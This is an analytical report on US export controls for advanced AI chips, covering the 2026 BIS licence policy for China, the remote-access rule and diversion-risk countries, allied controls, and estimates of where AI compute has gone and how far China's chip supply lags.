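BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant refusing nearly all of them. It now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is only just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000. The chip must also have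 been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China that fits just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and H20.

The seller then has to meet a list of conditions.

The United States limits exports of a chip model to China and Macau to 50% of the total processing performance (TPP) of that model shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China, ten times as many as the Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed Switzerland. The limit grows only as Americans buy more of the same model, so it will level off as they switch to newer ones.

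**Supply.** The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, and will not take factory capacity from chips for American users. Read literally, this condition could limit exports much more than the volume cap does, because the H200 is made on the same kind of production line as chips that American companies were waiting for. How strict it is depends largely on what BIS accepts as a normal lead time.

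**Testing.** An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must confirm, through testing in the United States, that the chips in every shipment are no more powerful than the application states. It may test a sample from each batch.

The seller must describe the buyer's security, rule out military use, and list any customers in China or seven other countries who will rent the chips remotely.

The testing condition also lets the US government collect a tariff on the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits at the same time, and Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, puts the government's share at 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for its test, and the government can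 charge a tariff when it does. The tariff on a $25,000 chip is $6,250.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it could more easily get them for one in Shanghai. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and may still refuse any of them, but Beijing's reaction soon mattered more than these terms.

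### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them, and the US government had long accepted this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed it in 2014. By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over such rentals. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry and from foreign governments that disliked the US having such broad power over an international service.

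BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates rental without that bill by controlling the chips used to provide it. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule but attributed the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation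 systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption is sizeable because Chinese internet companies use much of their computing to choose which products and videos to show users.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total TPP. That is about 760 H100s (at 15,800 each), or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It is only about 330 B200s. The table compares this threshold with the quantities in the Diffusion Rule.

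| Limit | Total TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity for Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence (2026 rule) | 12 million | 760 |
| One buyer's yearly orders without a licence (Diffusion Rule) | 27 million | 1,700 |
| National cap through 2027 (Diffusion Rule) | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Trusted national operator by the end of 2027 (Diffusion Rule) | 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

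A cluster of 760 H100s is useful for research and for serving a modest number of users, but the largest AI projects use more than a hundred times as many. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and this way of counting. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may face disputes over rentals from before the rule as well as after it.

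The rule's other main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Exporters don't need a licence for buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that they report the sales. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these reports as monthly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, which puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

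BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The 2023 licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and others apply again in their earlier form. But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule to all destinations. An H100 made in Taiwan is therefore subject to US law wherever it goes, even where it needs no licence.

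The effect is easiest to see by following a thousand H100s to different buyers.

| Buyer | Licence? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, for its own work in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| A Malaysian cloud company | Yes |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A Saudi company | Yes |
| A Norwegian data centre that will rent them all to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, case by case |
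| A Swiss bank, for its own work | No |

Microsoft's exclusion covers only the requirement for the five countries. If Microsoft planned to rent its thousand chips in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer, it would need a licence, like the Norwegian company.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Since January 2025, under a separate Bureau of Industry and Security rule, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approved or authorised status. The presumption is meant to stop a designer from passing off an AI processor as something harmless when ordering from TSMC. The November rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome it.

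### Should countries be in tiers at all?

The case for tiers rests partly on where cloud companies build. Harithas argues that American and allied companies choose sites for cheap power, easy permits and subsidies, and that the places offering these may not share American priorities or be able to keep Chinese buyers out. Each new site abroad is another place from which chips can be diverted. A published list of tiers lets a company know the limits before it builds, and trusted status rewards operators that spend money on security. Without a list, a government that wants chips has to negotiate with Washington, and may get better or worse terms than its neighbour for reasons that have little to do with diversion.

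Opponents considered the tiers crude. India and Malta had the same cap. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, although goods are supposed to move freely among all of them. The Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and warned that it would damage relations with dozens of allies, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*.

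They also argued that a partner government that could count on only 50,000 American chips would look for a second source, most likely Huawei. Its engineers would then write software for Huawei's chips, and the cost of rewriting it would keep the country with Huawei even if Washington later lifted the cap. The US would lose sales and, eventually, the ability to threaten to cut off the country's supply.

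The argument's last step is plausible, since moving software between makers' chips is slow and expensive. The first step is doubtful, at least for the 2020s. Huawei made only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025 and had a huge home market to supply. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking US export law, which gives any company that also needs Nvidia a reason to avoid them. Most middle-group countries would have stayed far below their caps anyway. The argument is much stronger for countries with the money and power to exceed 50,000 chips, such as India or the Gulf states, and over a decade rather than three years. The Diffusion Rule can't be used to test it, because the caps never applied.

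The present rules still treat countries differently, but on a different basis. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had listed possible replacements, including global licensing without tiers, direct deals with individual governments and targeted controls on smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia. The November rule mostly takes the last approach. It sets no national cap, so Malaysia can host as many chips as American companies want to install there, but Malaysian companies have to ask permission to buy their own. This avoids the complaint about quotas but may well strengthen the one about dependence, since a government that worries about relying on Washington is unlikely to be reassured by a data centre whose chips belong to Microsoft.

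### What the other exporting states control

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each have export laws, but have used them mostly to control the means of making chips. The United States has taken the lead in deciding who may buy finished chips.

The Dutch government has never let ASML send its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Since September 2023 it has also required export licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous-generation machines, and a year later it added two older models that the United States had already been controlling. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Both governments acted after months of American persuasion, and neither named China as the target.

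Taiwan took its most direct step in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to a list of companies to which Taiwanese firms need a permit to export controlled goods. South Korea, which matters because of its memory chips, restricts the transfer of important memory technology, but it was the United States that limited sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, in December 2024. In the same package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American authority to more foreign-made goods, including Korean memory.

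Washington uses both rewards and pressure to keep these governments aligned with its controls. It exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment from part of the December 2024 rule because the two countries had controls of their own. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that earlier that year BIS had created an exception to its licence requirements for countries that adopt equivalent controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools. Samsung and SK Hynix are more exposed to pressure because both run memory factories in China that need American equipment. They used to have standing permission to bring it in, but Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they now depend on one-year licences.

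Any of the four could obstruct the chip trade on its own, and Taiwan could obstruct it most. They would find it much harder to supply buyers that the United States had blocked, because their companies depend on American tools and fall under the foreign direct product rule. Their cooperation therefore mainly affects how many chips China can make, and has little effect on whether Brazil or Saudi Arabia can buy an H100.

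### Congress steps in, December 2026

Nearly all the rules above are agency regulations, which a president can change without Congress, as happened in January when H200-class chips went from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review. In December 2026, congressional leaders moved to write some of the limits into law. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill now includes language from the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Supporters of other measures like to attach them to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), criticism of Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and doubts about whether the company's leaders had obeyed export law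 persuaded lawmakers to back the restrictions. Nvidia says that it has always complied.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The ban would prevent the president from offering these chips in a trade deal next spring, but it would not reduce what China can buy today, because BIS already refuses such sales by default.

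CFi.CN's *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the Commerce Department would have to send some licence decisions to Congress for review. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to contain a mechanism that can detect diversion. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching controls. This suggests that many in Congress think the allies still allow too much. As of 9 December the text was final, but neither chamber had voted on it, and the November rule remained in force.

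## Where have AI chips gone since 2022, and does eligibility explain it?

Between October 2022 and November 2026, a company in Germany, Japan, Malaysia or Brazil could buy any number of H100s without a US licence, unless its parent company was based in China or another embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule's caps on Malaysia and Brazil never took effect, so for most of four years roughly 150 countries had the same eligibility as the closest US allies. Few countries in either group acquired many chips.

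### National shares

The best estimate of where the chips are comes from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026 and updated in November. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

That remainder, all the countries outside the United States and China, would amount to somewhere between 2.7 and 3.6 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Google alone owned. The range comes from two figures for the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, but Epoch AI also estimates that Google owned about 5 million, or a quarter of the total, which implies a figure closer to 20 million.

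The explorer combines customs records with data on domestic production because customs records miss any chip that never crosses a border, such as a Huawei chip made in China and installed in Shenzhen.

Another way to measure national shares is to add up the known clusters, which are large groups of chips connected to work on the same job. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) gives monthly totals of their rated speed, along with the value of imports under customs codes that include AI servers. Dividing those totals gives the last three rows of this table.

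| Measure | United States | China | European Union | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | part of the 18% | about 18%, with the EU |
| Known clusters, October 2022 | 51% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Known clusters, July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| Imports by value, January–July 2025 | 40% | 25%, with Hong Kong | 8% | 27% |

The cluster figures cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figure is a minimum. Because the sample is small, one new site can change a region's total substantially. The EU's total rose by 44% in June 2025 alone.

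Every country below the top two has a small share. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing, but Epoch AI described their role in AI clusters as marginal by May 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Oxford researchers who found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries. India had at least five and Japan at least four, while Africa and South America had almost none.

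These countries have a larger share of ordinary cloud computing than of AI chips. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, an unofficial tally by elchacal801, lists about 1,189 very large data centres in early 2025, with 54% in the United States, 16% in China, 6% in Japan, 5% in Germany and 4% in Britain. If the tally is roughly right, AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than cloud companies' existing large data centres are.

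### Why customs records need so much repair

Trade statistics sort goods by an international system of codes, and no code is just for AI chips. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) uses three codes. One includes complete Nvidia servers, another includes the boards that hold a server's GPUs, and the third covers computer parts such as graphics cards. All three also include equipment unrelated to AI. The United States has a more detailed code for GPUs, but imports under it fall far short of what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most GPUs enter the country already inside a server or attached to a board.

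Two governments can also record the same equipment under different codes. In July 2025, the United States recorded $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the three codes, and Taiwan recorded $13.3 billion of exports to the United States. The totals were close, but the United States recorded 69% of the value under the code for servers and Taiwan only 29%, so a researcher who tracked servers alone would get very different figures from the two countries. Adding the codes together doesn't always remove the discrepancy. In April 2024, Taiwan's total was 60% higher than the American one.

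Import figures count chips twice when a third country assembles them into servers. Suppose Taiwan sends $100 million of GPU boards to Mexico, where a factory puts them into servers and ships them to Texas. If we ignore the value the factory adds, world imports total $200 million and the US share is 50%, although every chip is in Texas. Mexico assembles much of its high-tech hardware for American buyers, which helps explain why the United States has 40% of the imports in the table but 72% of the compute. Another likely reason is that other countries' imports include a higher proportion of ordinary computers.

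Trading hubs distort the figures even more. In 2023, Hong Kong was the world's largest importer of both processors and servers, and the Netherlands was the third-largest importer of servers, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Much of what they import is soon re-exported, and the exporter's and importer's records of those shipments may not match. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A count based on Malaysia's records would therefore include over $3 billion of servers that were probably in China.

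Company accounts also don't reliably show where chips go. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue passed through its Singapore subsidiary. At $25,000 each, that would buy about four million H100s, more than Epoch AI's figures leave for all countries outside the United States and China combined. Nvidia sends many of its bills to Singapore, but most of the chips go elsewhere.

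### Countries with the same eligibility

Eligibility made almost no difference for at least about a hundred countries, which could have bought chips freely but had nowhere to run large numbers of them. The ITU reports that more than 150 countries have no data centre for advanced AI. The United States required licences for China and a little over 40 other countries, so even if all of those were among the 150, about a hundred would remain. Most of the remaining countries are poor, and many have weak grids.

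The European Union has an economy about two-thirds the size of America's and generates roughly three-fifths as much electricity. In July 2025, however, it had only 6% as much known cluster capacity, the equivalent of about 85,000 H100s against 1.4 million. Customs data put its imports at 20% of the American figure by value, but they also count ordinary office servers. Neither income nor total electricity comes close to explaining the gap on either measure, and European buyers needed no licence.

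The gap between the EU and the United States also widened while Europe could buy any chip Nvidia sold. In the first seven months of 2022, the EU's imports under the three customs codes were worth 35% of America's, and three years later they were worth 20%. Between October 2022 and July 2025, known cluster capacity grew 19-fold in the United States, 8-fold in China despite an American embargo, and 7-fold in the EU.

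That comparison needs some caution because the Chinese total includes domestic chips, may include smuggled ones, and started from a higher base. China might also have grown much faster without the controls, a question that requires evidence on China itself. But a falling share of the world's AI chips doesn't by itself show that export controls are holding a country back, because Europe's share halved without them.

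By December 2024, a month before BIS published the Diffusion Rule, the EU's share of known clusters had already fallen from 8% to about 3%, and the American share had risen from 51% to 62%. The exporter-side explanation could be defended by arguing that companies avoided building abroad because they expected limits on foreign sites, which the rule did propose, but the timing of these shifts counts against that argument.

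Announced projects don't follow eligibility closely either. Excluding China, the United States has 54% of the capacity in clusters existing or planned by 2030, the EU has 3% and all other countries have 43%, according to the Federal Reserve figures. De Soyres and colleagues highlight large planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed licences since 2023, while exports to Germany have not, yet developers have still announced enormous sites in the Gulf. Many announced data centres never open, and some of these plans assume licences that Washington may refuse.

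How quickly a developer can get a large new power connection probably matters more than how much electricity a country generates. The Tony Blair Institute (2024), a British think tank, reported that limited space and power were leading operators in Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Canada to replace many old servers with fewer, AI-optimised ones. Finland, where cold air makes cooling cheaper, had added 39,000 servers. All five countries were free to buy American chips. The report suggests that electricity supply affects where chips go within Europe, though a shortage may also make advanced chips more attractive because they do more work per watt.

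Income per person alone is a poor guide to where AI chips have gone. India's is less than a tenth of Japan's, but the ITU counts at least as many AI data centres in India as in Japan. Counting sites doesn't account for their size, so Japan may still have more chips.

These are all correlations across very few countries. Fewer than three dozen have significant AI data centres, the United States has more capacity than all the others combined, and the richest countries also tend to have good grids and large technology companies. No statistical method could reliably separate those causes with so few cases. Countries with the same eligibility differ so widely that eligibility alone cannot explain the distribution, but the evidence does not show how much of the difference comes from income, electricity supply or anything else.

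### The companies that choose the sites

Unlike Europe, the United States is home to the five largest hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that these companies together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It attributes the decline of Germany, Japan and France largely to the dominance of such companies.

The companies that own many of the chips were based in the United States long before the AI boom, so it is not circular to cite them when explaining why the country has so many. Amazon began renting out computers in 2006. By the time demand for AI took off, these companies had the cash to place huge orders, experience running data centres and an enormous number of customers. No European company had all three, and export rules were not the reason.

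Because these companies also build abroad, counting chips by owner gives a different geographic distribution than counting them by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts an H100 that Microsoft runs in Sweden as Microsoft's, while the imports explorer counts it as Swedish.

Together, the two maps suggest that American companies may own most of the AI chips outside the United States and China. If they own 85% of the world's AI chips and 72% of chips are in the United States, then at least 13% of the world's chips are American-owned and abroad. Few of those are likely to be in China, so they would make up most of the 18% in other countries, leaving only about 5% for everyone else's companies and governments. The 85% is hypothetical and the true share could be lower, but the five hyperscalers own 71% even without CoreWeave or xAI. The ownership data are also uncertain. Epoch AI groups many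 smaller owners under "Other" without saying where they are based, and its ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

According to the ITU, American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. For many countries, then, getting AI chips mostly means persuading a company like Microsoft or Google to build data centres there.

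The hyperscalers have put so many chips in the United States partly because their largest AI customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, and because training a model doesn't require a data centre near its users. The US government has also been unusually welcoming to AI imports. Fortune (2026) reports calculations by the economist Michael Waugh that the United States imported $265 billion of AI-related goods in 2025. At the end of that year, the effective tariff on such goods was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% on other goods, mostly because the government had exempted so many of them. Taxing a year's AI-related imports at the higher rate would have cost buyers roughly $20 billion more. The United States, the largest importer of AI chips, made an exception for them in the middle of a tariff campaign, although importers' acceptance is usually discussed as a question about Beijing.

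American demand can also reduce what other buyers receive while chips are scarce. In the first quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports under the three customs codes were worth about 22% of its GDP, and 37% of them went to the United States. In the second quarter, these exports were worth about 23% of GDP, but the American share rose to 59%. Exports to the rest of the world fell by a third relative to GDP. de Soyres and colleagues think that shipments to the United States may have come partly at other countries' expense, though they allow for other causes. Chinese buyers had stocked up early in the year and then faced new restrictions, and American buyers had reason to buy early in case tariffs rose. Still, buyers elsewhere could have remained fully eligible that spring and received fewer servers.

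### Where eligibility does show

American rules have affected where chips go among the countries that could buy freely, because they sent some Chinese demand abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel singled out Malaysia among the countries whose data centres gave Chinese companies access to GPUs, and estimated that it had recently added about three gigawatts of capacity. Filled with current AI chips, that capacity would provide about as much computing power as all the countries outside the United States and China had combined, so much of it must have been unfinished or meant for ordinary computing. Malaysia still attracted far more construction than its income would suggest, partly because it is next to crowded Singapore and probably also because the rules excluded China.

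Buyers may also have responded to rules before they took effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The Diffusion Rule's cap was due to apply from May. Some of the rise must have been computers for data centres that would have opened anyway, and some may have gone on to China, so the March figure doesn't measure how much companies bought to beat the cap.

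The clearest case came in November 2026, with the new licence requirement for Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia. Within days, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report. Buyers there wanted the servers, and their governments had not refused them. The pause was partly due to confusion. If deliveries to American-owned data centres, which are exempt, resume while Malaysian companies keep waiting, the rule may change who owns the chips in Malaysia more than how many chips the country has.

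## How far have US controls held down China's supply of chips?

China has most of what a country needs to install AI chips in huge numbers, including rich internet companies, experienced data centre operators and plenty of electricity. It also used to buy its chips from the United States, and Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). If export controls decide where chips go in any country, they should do so in China.

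Chinese companies' purchases under each version of the US rules are the strongest evidence that export controls decide which countries get AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates legal sales of each type of chip. The monthly rates below are its totals for each period divided by the number of months in that period.

| Period | Main Nvidia chips on sale in China | Chips a month | H100-equivalents a month |
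|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 8,000 | 2,600 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 88,000 | 13,000 |

After the 2023 rule made Chinese companies switch from the H800 to the much slower H20, they bought more than four times as many chips a month, for practically the same total rated computing power. Buyers short of money, electricity or interest would not have increased their purchases that much. Meanwhile, American companies were buying full-speed H100s and building far larger clusters.

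Rated computing power understates how useful the H20 is. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. The 2023 rule therefore limited China's ability to train models more than its ability to run them for users.

### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than each of the leading American hyperscalers, and that their share had been falling. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

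ChinaTalk's figures help reconcile the estimates. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of a world total of 20 million. Adding chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers raises China's share to 7%, adding smuggled chips raises it to about 9%, and adding chips rented abroad raises it to 14%, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 9% is close to the roughly 10% in Epoch AI's imports explorer. ChinaTalk's range for the full total is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, but a second calculation, based on the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, also came to about 2.8 million.

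China's stock of AI chips has grown quickly, but its share has fallen because the United States' stock grew faster. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025. That is 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected another 32% growth by the end of that year.

### What would China have had without the controls?

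China's share of known clusters fell from 30% to 18% between October 2022 and July 2025, but Europe's share halved without any controls, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the controls held China back. A fair test compares China's actual supply with what it would have had without the controls, given the same money, electricity and worldwide chip shortage. "Without the controls" has to mean without any of them, including the limits on chipmaking machines, on memory and on what TSMC may make for Chinese designers.

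Growth elsewhere gives a rough range for China's share without the controls. If China's known clusters had grown 7-fold over that period, as the EU's did, its share in July 2025 would have been about 16%, slightly below its actual share. If they had grown 19-fold, as US clusters did, it would have been about 34%. China would probably have been closer to the American end of this range, because it has its own large cloud companies and AI developers. But it would probably have grown more slowly than the United States, because its companies earn much less from AI and would have had to outbid American buyers for chips while they were scarce.

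A more cautious estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have spent no more than they did. They bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in rated computing power to 224,000 H100s. If an H100 cost twice as much as an H20, the same money would have bought 750,000 H100s, with more than three times the computing power. The difference, roughly half a million H100-equivalents from only 17 months of purchases, would have added nearly 30% to all the AI chips ChinaTalk counted inside China.

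The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank assumed the figure of three million, and Nvidia might never have supplied that many, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how small Chinese production is.

### Why Chinese factories have not filled the gap

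Huawei's output of AI chips is rising fast. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. But Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is only 6%.

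Chinese engineers can design competitive chips. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, which on paper slightly outperformed Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit calculations. Biren needed TSMC to manufacture it, but US restrictions prevented that, and the chip never reached large-scale production.

Chinese designers therefore depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead until 2030.

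Defects matter more on a large chip than on a small one. If they fall at random, the share of working chips is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. On the same process, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. In this example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. These are not SMIC's real yields, which Blablová and Rahman give as below 50% for this class of chip, against TSMC's 90%. Huawei pays for the better yield in speed, since the Ascend 950 performs only about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100.

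High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit on China's chip supply. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before the United States restricted sales, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Chinese factories have only begun to make it. Huawei has therefore split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR, which processes users' requests, has slower memory that China can already make in quantity. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory because it generates the answers, which requires faster memory.

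| Chip | Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 |

A third of Huawei's chips in 2026 thus depend on foreign memory that the company can no longer buy legally. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be about 200 times as large, because Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte, according to Epoch AI. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap in memory to narrow to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to 9 times, so Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times as large. Even if China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold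 by the end of 2030, Huawei would make at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

So the controls reduce China's supply twice, by keeping out finished chips and by keeping out what Chinese factories need to replace them.

### One of China's largest data centres

Huawei has built a large data centre for its own chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much computing hardware each building could cool. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. The paper estimates that three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The total could be as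 low as 36,000 H100s or as high as 141,000, about 3% or 12% of Colossus 2.

Of the other Chinese sites reviewed closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But comparing the largest sites exaggerates the national gap. On Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and it spreads its chips over more sites. The size of the largest sites matters most for training the largest models, which is easier with the chips in one place.

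Horinger is not short of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the three buildings supply their computing hardware with 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with around 800 watts in a data centre full of Nvidia's B200s. China can supply the extra power, and TIME describes its AI development as short of chips but with ready access to energy. Epoch AI also assumes, from a reported figure for the district, that about a quarter of the racks are empty. The empty racks could mean too few chips or too few customers, but they don't suggest a shortage of space.

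### What Chinese companies report

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the new American rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China" (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). He expected Tencent's next models to take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might reduce its long-term data centre target (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

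Reports on domestic supply are better evidence than the two executives' warnings to investors, because executives have reason to blame Washington for delays and both were talking about chips they rent abroad. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, who says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet Chinese demand. The delay suggests a real shortage, since a company that wants foreign customers is unlikely to turn them away without one.

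These shortages also contradict a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs.

### Did the controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

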